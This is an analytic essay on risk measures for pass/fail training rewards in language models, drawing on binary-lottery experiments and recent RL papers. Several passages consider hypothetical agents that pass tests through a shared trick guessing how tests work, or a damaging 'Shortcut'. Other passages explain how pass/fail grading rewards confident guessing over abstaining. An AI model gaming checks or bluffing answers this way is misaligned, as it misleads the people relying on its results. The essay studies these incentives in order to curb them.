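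Smith proposed the idea in 1961. Roth and Malouf thought of it independently and first put it into practice in 1979. In 1986 Berg and three co-workers extended it so that experimenters could give participants any risk attitude they wanted to study, by choosing how earnings convert into chances of winning the prize. In one example from Berg and colleagues' survey, participants earn up to 2 "francs", and the chance of the prize is (francs/2)². One franc for certain gives a 25% chance, while a coin flip between 0 and 2 francs gives a 50% chance. Even a very timid participant should take the coin flip, because the risk attitude comes entirely from the conversion and not from the participant's own attitude to money.

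Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, name the two axioms that the procedure requires:

- **Monotonicity.** Of two lotteries with the same two prizes, a person prefers the one with the higher chance of the better prize.
- **Reduction of compound lotteries.** A person is indifferent between a lottery with several stages and a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

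Reduction is the more demanding of the two. Suppose a coin flip gives either 72 or 16 tickets, and each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning the prize. The overall chance is half of 72% plus half of 16%, or 44%. A person who satisfies the axiom treats the coin flip as a 44% chance and therefore prefers it to 38 tickets for certain. Together the axioms play the same part as the two conditions of the theorem in the previous section, since reduction means that only the final distribution matters. They are weaker than expected-utility theory, so the procedure should also work for some people who violate that theory.

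### Do people behave as the theory predicts?

Berg and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop the 1986 version, made the case in favour. Their main evidence comes from four-bidder auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Risk-neutral bidders should offer three quarters of what the item is worth to them. Cautious bidders should offer more, and the excess should grow with the item's value. In auctions that paid dollars, the excess grew by 0.107 for every unit of value. When inexperienced bidders received lottery chances instead, this figure fell to 0.054, and it fell to 0.007 when such bidders returned for a second series. But it stayed at 0.110 for people who had already taken part in dollar auctions. Their bidding habits seem to have persisted after the incentives changed.

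The survey also covers the 1986 experiment, which offered pairs of bets with the same average payoff but different variances. Participants induced to be risk averse chose the low-variance bet most of the time, and for some pairs all of them did. Those induced to seek risk nearly always chose the high-variance bet.

Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave one group lottery tickets and another group money for the same kinds of choices and valuations, and found significantly larger departures from risk neutrality in the ticket group. The gap widened when participants could easily look up each option's average payoff, which should have made the correct choice easier. According to Oechssler and Sofianos, experimenters largely stopped using the procedure after this.

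Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing risk neutral preferences with binary lotteries*, revived the procedure with a deliberately simple test. They used choices between lotteries because the auction evidence relies on the assumption that bidders play equilibrium strategies against one another. Their participants were generally risk averse when the lotteries paid money, and the procedure produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when participants made several choices and were paid for one chosen at random. These results support the procedure only in part, because participants can shift towards risk neutrality and still be far from it.

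Oechssler and Sofianos then tested 119 people at Heidelberg on two standard measures of risk attitude. Each token was worth a one-percentage-point chance of winning 5 euros. In one task, participants chose among 38 tokens for certain and three coin flips, which paid 52 or 28 tokens, 72 or 16, and 84 or 0. These four options gave overall chances of winning of 38%, 40%, 44% and 42%, so everyone should have chosen the flip between 72 and 16. Only 34% did, while 58% chose one of the two safer options.

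The other task was a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the riskier one improved down the list. Anyone who maximizes the chance of winning should switch to the riskier one after the fourth row. Of the 110 people who switched at most once, 17% switched there and 74% switched later. Only 11 people made the best choice in both tasks.

They also compared these results with earlier studies in the same laboratory that had paid money. On the ten-choice task, the share of risk-neutral participants ranged from 15% to 26% across the earlier studies, and the distribution of choices among the 947 participants in those studies did not differ significantly from the one with tokens. The procedure seemed to make no difference. *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), a published follow-up, again found that fewer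 than half of participants behaved as if they were risk neutral, but a structural model of their choices gave modest evidence of a slight shift in that direction.

Low stakes may partly explain the errors. A person who took 38 certain tokens instead of the best coin flip lowered their chance of winning 5 euros by six percentage points, a loss of 30 cents on average. But low stakes can't fully explain the errors, since most of them were toward caution.

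Another possible explanation is that the reduction axiom failed. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, tested the axiom and found no violations among people who made a single paid choice, but did find them among people who made 40 choices and were paid for one at random. The Heidelberg participants faced several stages of chance: a coin picked the task, a die could pick the row, another coin or die settled the lottery, and two more dice decided the prize. It seems plausible that many of them never combined these stages, and instead treated tokens as a kind of money and were as cautious with them as they usually are with money. The 2013 result is some evidence against this explanation, because the procedure still worked there with several choices.

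On balance, the procedure appears to work best with one simple choice or after practice, and poorly in the standard tasks. Oechssler and Sofianos mention that paying people the average result of many plays of the same choice has done better. This removes most of the risk instead of relying on people to ignore it.

### Scoring beliefs

The same device can help find out what people believe. To learn how likely someone thinks an event is, an experimenter can use a quadratic scoring rule, which subtracts the squared error of the person's report from a fixed amount. A report of r scores 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't, so a report of 0.30 scores 0.51 or 0.91.

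A risk-neutral person maximizes their average score by reporting honestly, but a risk-averse person paid in money moves their report towards one half, where the score is 0.75 whatever happens. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) calculate that someone with typical risk aversion and a belief of 0.30 would report 0.34.

The binarized scoring rule pays the score as a chance of winning one prize instead. For a person with belief π, the overall chance of winning works out to

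1 − π(1 − π) − (r − π)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is largest when r = π, so honest reporting is best whatever a person's attitude to risk. But the incentive is weak, because the penalty for small departures from honesty is tiny. With a prize of $50, reporting 0.34 instead of 0.30 lowers the chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, which costs 8 cents on average.

Experimental results have been more favorable to this use of the procedure. Harrison and colleagues describe an experiment by Hossain and Okui in which participants knew the true probabilities and reported them more accurately when paid in lottery chances than when paid in money. In their own experiment, average reports from people paid in lottery chances matched the beliefs of people paid in money, as estimated by a statistical model that corrected for risk aversion.

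A later experiment is harder to interpret. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, asked 126 people to spread tokens over the possible shares of red balls in a cage. Reports averaged about 2 percentage points higher with lottery payment than with money, which was not a significant difference. They counted this as a success because theory predicts that ordinary risk aversion barely distorts such reports, but a procedure that did nothing would have produced the same result.

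It is also unclear whether experimenters need the rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a blog post about a comparison of elicitation methods, reports the conclusion that asking people to introspect may be at least as accurate in online studies and costs less.

### What the experiments imply for trained models

The experiments test whether people satisfy the two axioms, but not whether p is the right target. A person who takes 38 certain tokens doesn't show that p is the wrong target, since that person has a lower chance at the same 5 euros and gets nothing in exchange, except perhaps a feeling of safety.

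They also can't show how a trained model will behave. Human participants have to understand that tokens are chances, combine the stages and then act on the result, and they may still be cautious because money is involved. Training on a pass/fail reward doesn't require a model to reason this way, because the updates favour a higher p whether or not the model represents the task as a lottery. The human failures at Heidelberg are therefore no reason to expect pass/fail training to produce risk-averse models.

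The successes also aren't evidence that a trained model will maximize p. Training can stall or generalize badly to new tasks. A language model that reads a description of a token lottery might also reproduce the caution in the human writing it learned from. Only tests on models could show how often that happens.

### Failures that do not differ

In the formula in Berg and colleagues' survey, the utility of each prize depends on the prize and on X, a list of everything else that the person cares about. The argument assumes that X is the same whichever strategy the person chooses and whether or not the person wins. Otherwise, expected utility does not reduce to p. Their auctions contain a small exception, because bidders seemed to enjoy winning for its own sake. Berg and colleagues did not expect the lottery procedure to remove the overbidding that this caused.

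The condition holds by design in the roulette problem and in the laboratory, where every gambler who fails ends with 0 and every participant who loses goes home without the 5 euros. It is also close to true for rejected proofs and for a coding agent practising in a sandbox that developers delete after each attempt, but it is false when the same agent works on a codebase that people depend on.

Small differences between failures can change the ranking. If a pass is worth 1 and Shortcut's wreck is worth 0, Careful is the better choice on average whenever its near miss is worth more than 1/15, even for someone with no risk aversion. The case for maximizing p therefore holds only when no one cares about the differences between failures.

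## Measuring risk across tasks, stages or hypotheses

The theorem about pass/fail rewards covers a risk measure applied once, to the distribution of a single verdict. A designer can keep the pass/fail reward and apply the measure to the total reward over many tasks instead. The total can take many values, so the success probability on one task no longer determines its distribution. A designer can also apply a measure to the successive stages of one attempt, or to an agent's hypotheses about its situation.

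### Averaging over prompts

A language model learns from thousands of prompts at once, so its training already involves many verdicts. Methods that add a risk measure usually apply it to each prompt separately and then average. If p_x is the success probability on prompt x, the objective is

J = E_x[g(p_x)]

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example of this structure by Chaudhary and colleagues, who took CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt and averaged the results. Their scores came from a reward model trained on human preferences, which can score a terrible answer below a mediocre one, so the scores had a lower tail for CVaR to measure. With a pass/fail reward, each prompt's CVaR would depend only on p_x, the probability of passing.

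If the model could choose its answers to each prompt without affecting the others, the terms of J would separate and the theorem would apply to each one. The best choice on every prompt would still be the one with the highest p_x.

In practice all prompts share one set of parameters, so a change that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. The shape of g then matters because it determines how much success on one prompt is worth giving up for success on another. Suppose a model must become either a specialist, which passes an easy prompt with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1, or a generalist, which passes the easy prompt with probability 0.5 and the hard one with probability 0.4.

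| Objective, averaged over the two prompts | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| At least one pass in four attempts | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Applying risk aversion to each prompt separately pushes training towards prompts the model already solves, because the usual risk measures speed up learning where the pass probability p is high. Maximizing the chance of at least one pass in several attempts pushes training towards hard prompts instead.

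### Training for several attempts

Researchers call that last objective pass@k, where k is the number of independent attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a common way to score models when a program can check each attempt. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Tang and colleagues first proposed training on it directly, and Walder and Karkhanis extended the idea to rewards with many values. The extended objective, max@k, is the expected best reward among k attempts.

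Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, start from a defect in the obvious way of doing this. That method treats k answers as a group and gives every answer in the group the best reward among them. A wrong answer then earns full credit whenever it shares a group with a correct one, which they call "hitchhiking". RSPO removes the problem by working out how much each answer contributes on its own. The result is the derivative of pass@k with respect to p. A correct answer gets the weight

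k(1 − p)^(k−1)

and a wrong answer gets no weight. For k = 4 the weight is about 2.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.03 at p = 0.8. Extra reliability on a prompt that the model passes four times in five is worth almost nothing if it has four attempts.

Since p is unknown, RSPO samples n answers to each prompt and counts the c correct ones. For each correct answer, it replaces (1 − p)^(k−1) with the fraction of groups of k − 1 other answers that contain no correct one. With 16 answers and k = 4, each correct answer gets a weight of 4 if it is the only one, 1.9 if there are four, and 0 if there are 14 or more.

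Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8 and tested it on five problem sets. RSPO beat the hitchhiking method throughout, and the hitchhiking method got worse as k grew. RSPO usually did best when k was the same in training and testing. On one competition set, for example, ordinary training (k = 1) gave the best result for a single attempt, and training with k = 8 gave the best result for eight attempts.

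They describe pass@k as a risk-seeking objective, which is accurate for rewards with many values. In their opening example, one policy always earns 6 and another averages 5, but the best of two attempts with the second policy averages 7.5. Max@k with k = 2 therefore favours the second policy, which has the worse failures. With a pass/fail reward, pass@k cannot favour the policy with the lower average on a single prompt, because it rises with the success probability p. If someone will make k attempts, check them all and discard the failures, pass@k is the success probability of the whole procedure. The case for maximizing p then applies to pass@k unchanged, including the condition that discarded failures do no harm.

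### Exponential utility on each prompt

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a standard risk measure for a similar purpose in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They start from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average. Ordinary GRPO often makes a model more accurate on one attempt but less varied across many. On one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised average pass@1 from 9.9% to 11.8% but lowered pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

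Their variant, RS-GRPO, maximizes

(1/b) log E[exp(bR)]

for each prompt and averages over prompts. This is exponential utility with strength β = −b, so a positive b seeks risk. As b grows, the objective moves from the average reward towards the best possible reward, but on a pass/fail reward it still rises with p.

RS-GRPO changes only the score each answer gets in training. If 4 of 16 answers to a prompt are correct, the simplest form of GRPO scores each correct answer 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. RS-GRPO with b = 2 scores them 0.92 and −0.31. Both scores are 1.23 times as large, so here too the risk measure changes only the length of the update. The table compares these multipliers with those of risk-averse exponential utility and pass@4.

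| Objective | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| RS-GRPO, b = 2 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Pass@4 | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

RS-GRPO favours hard prompts less strongly than pass@4 does, and it always gives the easy ones some weight. Jiang and colleagues consider this its main advantage, since most pass@k methods stop learning from a prompt once the model's success rate on it passes a threshold.

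Training with RS-GRPO instead of GRPO raised pass@32 by about 4 percentage points on average across five models and six sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose by about 2 points on three of the models and stayed roughly level on the other two. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, for example, pass@1 rose from 26.6% to 28.6% and pass@32 from 45.3% to 48.3%. Two dedicated pass@k methods had higher pass@32 on that model (49.8% and 51.0%) but slightly lower pass@1 than GRPO. On two of the models, RS-GRPO still did worse than the untrained model when the number of attempts was very large.

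Their explanation is that risk seeking helps training escape a mediocre solution. In a toy problem with 100 options, the policy started near an option worth 0.6, and the best option was worth 1.0. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with b of at least 4 reached 1.0. But this example depends on the intermediate reward. Their proof that ordinary training can reduce the probability of the best option also assumes a reward strictly between the best and the worst. Pass/fail rewards have no such value, so the gains on pass/fail mathematics probably come from the shift of effort between prompts.

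Success rates on individual prompts fit this reading. RS-GRPO solved more problems at least once and made a few more errors on easy ones. Its success rate rose from 0 to as much as 0.4 on 8% of prompts and fell from that range to 0 on 3%. It lost a perfect success rate on 3% of prompts and gained one on 1%.

### Why more attempts can mean a worse first attempt

The loss on easy prompts can outweigh the gain, and some pass@k methods do lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to interference between prompts, even though the two objectives agree on each prompt taken alone. Two prompts interfere negatively if a small update that raises the success probability on one lowers it on the other, which means that their gradients ∇p_x point in partly opposite directions.

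Suppose a single parameter affects three prompts. Increasing it raises p at a rate of 1 on two easy prompts, where p is 0.8, and lowers p at a rate of 1 on a hard prompt, where p is 0.1. Average pass@1 therefore changes at a rate of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33, so ordinary training increases the parameter. For pass@4, the prompts have weights of 0.03, 0.03 and 2.92, which makes the average rate about −0.95, so training decreases the parameter. The model gets better at the hard prompt and worse at both easy ones, and its average pass@1 falls.

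Barakat and colleagues show that this kind of conflict arises only if the prompts that pass@k weights heavily are the ones that interfere with the rest. They also prove that, when it does arise, a sufficiently small pass@k step raises pass@k but lowers pass@1. If a deployed model gets only one attempt per task, training it on pass@k may therefore make it succeed less often, without making its failures any milder.

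### When training penalizes leaving a reference policy

Many training methods also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before training. The penalty makes g matter even without interference, because each prompt's best success probability is now below 1. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) solves this case exactly for pass@k. In the paper, "sharpening" means training that concentrates a model on solutions it could already find easily.

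Let τ be the strength of the penalty, p₀ the reference policy's success probability and p* the optimal one. Then

log[p*/(1 − p*)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] = k(1 − p*)^(k−1)/τ

The left side is the increase in the log-odds of passing. For k = 1 the right side is 1/τ on every prompt. For larger k it shrinks as p* rises. With τ = 0.5, the solutions are:

| Reference success probability | Optimum for k = 1 | Optimum for k = 4 |
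|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Pass@4 puts much more effort into the hardest prompt and almost none into the easiest. In the middle row, its result is slightly lower than that of ordinary training because its weight drops below 1 once p exceeds about 0.37.

The formula implies that ordinary training would reach the same optimum if each prompt had its own penalty strength, τ/(k(1 − p*)^(k−1)). Matrenok and colleagues used this to train with one new answer per prompt instead of k. They estimated p₀ for each prompt once at the start, which added at most 5% to training time. Their method matched one that needs k new answers per prompt every time. On a 2026 mathematics competition, training with k = 1 usually improved single-attempt results the most, and training with a larger k overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

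In this solution, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every passing answer by one factor and that of every failing answer by another. If half of the reference model's failures on a prompt were near misses and half were severe, the same is true after training. The penalty therefore preserves whatever caution the reference model had when it failed, and increasing k does not add any.

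### Bundles of questions

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, applies a risk measure to a total, the number of correct answers in a bundle of several questions. The paper argues that the binary reward for one question gives little information about the distribution of performance. Its objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of bundle scores, ordinary weight to the next 60%, and none to the top 20%.

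Bundling questions shrinks the range of pass probabilities over which CVaR is flat. RiskPO ignores the top 20% of scores, so a single question gives no signal when its pass probability p is below 0.2. A bundle of five equally hard questions with independent answers gives no signal only when (1 − p)^5 exceeds 0.8, which requires p below about 0.044.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.65% on six hard mathematics benchmarks, against 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for the strongest competing method. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.25% with bundles of five, 66.65% with bundles of ten and 65.80% with bundles of one, against 66.55% for GRPO, which uses no risk measure. The risk measure therefore didn't help on single verdicts, as we would expect from the theorem, although differences of a point or two are too small to prove much.

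The theorem that gives RiskPO's gradient assumes a continuous reward distribution, but the score of a five-question bundle has only six possible values. This gap in the theory may not matter much, because the objective is a combination of CVaRs at different levels, and the same formula holds for a discrete score except at levels where the quantile is ambiguous. Ties still weaken the signal, since many bundles have the same score.

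Ren and colleagues call their method, RiskPO, risk-averse and report that a risk-seeking version did worse, while Jiang and colleagues call theirs, RS-GRPO, risk-seeking. Both methods put more weight on hard questions, and the labels differ because the groups measure risk over different things. RiskPO compares bundles of questions, and the worst bundles tend to contain hard ones. RS-GRPO compares answers to one question, where seeking risk means giving more weight to a rare success. Both groups wanted more exploration, meaning that the model keeps trying varied solutions instead of settling early on a few, and neither set out to curb gambling.

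RiskPO can do little about long shots because it draws the answers in a bundle independently, so the distribution of the score depends only on each question's success probability. Raising one of these probabilities while holding the others fixed raises the chance of reaching any given score, so no monotone risk measure rates the change as worse. For example, over ten independent tasks, the worst fifth of outcomes averages 0.72 passes for Careful and 1.11 for Shortcut.

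### Successes that come together

A risk measure applied to the total reward across tasks can detect when tasks pass or fail together, which it cannot do with a single pass/fail reward. Suppose an agent has ten tasks. It can solve each one properly, succeeding independently with probability 0.6, or use one trick that passes all ten with probability 0.65 and otherwise fails all ten. The trick might be a script that relies on a guess about how the tests work.

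| Measure on the number of passes | Separate solutions | Shared trick |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5.76 | 4.23 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | 5.88 | 5.29 |

The trick has the higher success probability on each task alone, so any risk measure applied to one verdict at a time ranks it at least as high as the alternative. All three risk measures rank it lower when applied to the total. This reduces one kind of gambling, in which many tasks are staked on a single bet.

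This protection can greatly reduce the average number of passes. At α = 0.2, CVaR is higher for the separate solutions until the trick works about 88% of the time. An agent maximizing it would therefore reject a trick that works 85% of the time and averages 8.5 passes, and choose separate solutions that average 6. A larger α would sacrifice fewer passes on average but give less protection.

The training procedure must also keep the dependence between tasks. If the trick works or fails for a reason common to a whole session, all ten results must come from the same session. Drawing each answer separately, as RiskPO does, would turn one 65% chance of ten passes into ten independent 65% chances of one pass, and every monotone measure would then rank the trick at least as high as the separate solutions.

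### Stage by stage

When an attempt has many steps, the agent learns along the way how well it is going. A nested risk measure uses this information by applying a risk measure to the last step, treating the result as the value of reaching that step, and repeating this for each earlier step back to the start.

Nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step, can choose the plan that is less likely to pass, as an example with α = 0.5 shows. Plan A has two steps, each of which works with probability 0.7, and passes only if both work, so it passes with probability 0.49. Plan B has one step and passes with probability 0.50. Once Plan A's first step has worked, the plan is worth 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. At the start, the agent faces a 0.7 chance of something worth 0.4 and a 0.3 chance of 0, so Plan A is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Plan B is worth 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0, so nested CVaR chooses Plan A.

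The result follows from the limit on the pessimistic adversary, which at α = 0.5 can at most double the probability of any outcome. It can raise Plan B's failure rate from 0.5 to 1 in one move. Against Plan A, it can only raise the failure rate at each step from 0.3 to 0.6, which leaves a 0.4 chance of surviving each step.

The two plans differ in when their uncertainty resolves. If Plan A's 0.49 probability of success came from many tiny risks in sequence, its value would approach 0.49^(1/α), or 0.24, and a single bet would need a success probability of 0.62 to match it. If the designer instead counted Plan A's two steps as one, its value would drop to 0. So the ranking depends on how the designer divides the attempt into stages.

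Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) generalize this in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*. A risk measure is time-consistent if it ranks one option at least as high as another today whenever it is certain to do so tomorrow. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, the time-consistent measures that depend only on the outcome's distribution and on how information about it arrives are exactly those built backwards from law-invariant one-step measures. Nested CVaR is one of these. A time-consistent measure that depends on the final distribution alone must be exponential utility, with the plain average as its limiting case. Kupper and Schachermayer proved this result, and Beiglböck and colleagues give a new proof that needs only two periods.

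Exponential utility avoids this problem because its stages combine by ordinary averaging. After any stage, exp(−β × value) equals the expected exp(−βR) given what has happened so far, and averaging these conditional expectations gives the expectation at the start. For Plan A with β = 2, the value after the first success is 0.465. The value at the start is 0.276, exactly that of a single bet with success probability 0.49. Plan B has a higher value, 0.283, so it is preferred. However, *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that time consistency fails if β changes from one stage to the next.

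Risk measures are usually nested because the alternative can be inconsistent. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) gives an example in which an agent that reapplies one ordinary risk measure at every stage makes a plan and later wants to abandon it. The agent can instead commit in advance to the plan that looked best at the start. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares these options for CVaR and shows that, at α = 0.1, the nested version accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. This can happen because nested CVaR looks only at the worst tenth of outcomes at each stage. If a loss of 5 requires two one-in-ten mishaps in a row, its probability is 1%, but the mishap fills the worst tenth of each stage, so nested CVaR treats the loss as certain. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*,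 notes that a single measure on the total is easy to interpret but may be inconsistent over time, while a nested one is consistent but hard to interpret.

For a single pass/fail verdict, this inconsistency hardly arises. The overall success probability is the average of the success probabilities at later stages, so an agent that maximizes it at the start has no reason to change its plan afterwards. The only exceptions are ties, such as those in the flat region of CVaR. Nesting therefore solves a problem that pass/fail tasks mostly don't have, and it can lower the chance of passing. It does discourage bets that settle everything at once, which might appeal to a designer who wants an agent to proceed by small, checkable steps. But a step-by-step plan that fails disastrously still has the same value as one that narrowly fails.

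### Risk over hypotheses

An agent is often unsure about a fact that affects its chances of passing. Suppose an instruction to a coding agent has two equally likely meanings, and the agent does not know which one the tests check. A hedged solution passes with probability 0.5 under either meaning. A committed solution passes with probability 0.9 if the agent guesses the meaning correctly and 0.2 if it does not.

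The committed solution has the higher overall success probability, 0.55 against 0.50, so a risk measure applied to the pass/fail verdict ranks it higher. CVaR at α = 0.5, for example, is 0.1 for the committed solution and 0 for the hedged one. The designer can instead compute the success probability under each hypothesis and apply the measure to those two probabilities. The worst half is then the less favourable hypothesis, under which the success probability is 0.2 for the committed solution and 0.5 for the hedged one, so the hedged solution ranks higher.

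This is a nested measure with a different rule at each of its two stages. The agent is risk-averse about the first stage, which reveals the hypothesis, and averages over the second, which is ordinary luck. The measure is also closely related to the one on totals. If the same unknown meaning applies to several tasks, the agent's guess is right or wrong for all of them, and CVaR on the total number of passes starts to favour hedging.

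| Number of tasks | Hedged, average passes in worst half | Committed, average passes in worst half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 2.00 |

The ranking changes once there is a second task. As the number of tasks grows, luck on individual tasks averages out, and the share of passes in the worst half approaches 0.5 for the hedged solution and 0.2 for the committed one, the same values as before. Caution over hypotheses therefore seems most reasonable when one guess will affect many tasks. For a task that occurs only once, caution lowers the chance of passing from 0.55 to 0.50, with no benefit that would show up in the pass/fail result.

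The designer has to decide what counts as a hypothesis and how likely each one is. This is hard because almost any piece of luck can be described as an unknown fact. A designer who treated the outcome of every test as a separate hypothesis would again be applying the risk measure to the pass/fail verdict. Training would also require a version of the task environment for each hypothesis, to estimate the success probability under each one.

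Applying a risk measure across hypotheses can make an agent choose Careful over Shortcut if Shortcut's success depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose Shortcut passes 50% of the time under one hypothesis and 10% under the other, averaging 30%, while Careful passes 25% of the time under both. At α = 0.5, Careful scores 0.25 and Shortcut 0.10. But if Shortcut passes 30% of the time under both hypotheses, the agent chooses it again, however much damage Shortcut does in the other 70% of cases.

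## Scoring a wrong answer below no answer

Measuring risk across tasks, stages or hypotheses leaves each verdict at 1 or 0. Other researchers think the reward itself is missing an outcome. An agent can abstain by declining to give an answer or submit a result, but pass/fail grading gives an abstention the same 0 as a wrong answer. They propose a wrong-answer penalty, which scores a wrong answer below an abstention.

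### Pass/fail grading never favours abstention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal statement. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version with the same result and proof in *Nature* in 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

A question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions, such as "I don't know". A binary grader gives every response either 1 or 0, gives at least one response a 1, and gives every abstention a 0. The test-taker knows these rules but not which responses earn a 1, so its beliefs are a probability distribution over the possible graders. Under any such distribution, an abstention never has the highest expected score.

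Every possible grader gives a 1 to at least one response that is not an abstention, so the probabilities that the non-abstaining responses are correct add up to at least 1. If there are N of them, at least one is correct with probability 1/N or more. Its expected score is therefore positive, which is higher than the 0 that an abstention scores.

Risk measures don't change this, because abstaining is a strategy with a success probability of 0. A heavy variance penalty can make abstaining score higher than a guess, but a deliberately wrong answer then scores just as high.

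Among the ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know". It uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, with instructions that suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. On four-option multiple-choice tests, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average and abstaining earns nothing (Ravikumar, 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"*).

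Penalizing wrong answers affects how models rank. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below give each model's average score when a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns 0 or −1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.160 | −0.048 |
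| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.206 | −0.562 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 1, both models score lower than a model that never answers.

GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from its caution. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

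### The penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. An agent that is right with probability p expects

p − L(1 − p)

from answering. This is above 0 only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the designer solves L/(1 + L) = t for L, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3, and 0.9 needs 9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.) A threshold of 0 needs no penalty, which is ordinary pass/fail grading.

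Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions and its confidence is accurate. It is 95% sure of its answer on 50 questions, 60% sure on 30, and 20% sure on the other 20. The table shows what each group adds to the total score if the model answers the questions in it.

| Penalty | 50 questions at 95% | 30 questions at 60% | 20 questions at 20% | Best policy | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
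| 0 | 47.5 | 18 | 4 | Answer all | 69.5 |
| 1 | 45 | 6 | −12 | Answer the first 80 | 51 |
| 3 | 40 | −18 | −44 | Answer the first 50 | 40 |

With a penalty of 3, a model that answered everything would score −22.

Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of penalizing errors to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Some exams also penalize errors, including India's engineering entrance tests and, in earlier years, the American SAT. The newer proposal is to state the penalty in the question, as exam instructions do, so that a model can adjust to it. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues propose doing this with a sentence that gives the threshold and the penalty. In the *Nature* version, they prefer an equivalent scheme in which a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, because people find it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess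 is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the one with a penalty.

### Risk measures with three outcomes

The penalty also lets risk measures affect the agent's choice to answer again. If a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, an agent that maximizes its average score answers when p is above 0.5. All three risk measures from the first section give an abstention a score of 0 because its outcome is certain, so a risk-averse agent answers only when its measure gives the attempt a positive score.

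**Exponential utility.** The score is positive when E[exp(−βR)] is below 1, which here means

p e^(−β) + (1 − p) e^β < 1

Solving for p gives p > 1/(1 + e^(−β)). At β = 1 the agent needs a confidence of 0.73, and at β = 2 it needs 0.88.

**CVaR.** If wrong answers make up less than the worst fraction α, right answers fill the rest of the tail, and

CVaR_α = 1 − 2(1 − p)/α

This is positive when p > 1 − α/2. At α = 0.5 the threshold is 0.75, and at α = 0.25 it is 0.875.

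The average reward is 2p − 1 and its variance is 4p(1 − p). With a variance penalty of weight λ = 0.5, the objective simplifies to 2p² − 1, which is positive when p > 1/√2, or about 0.71.

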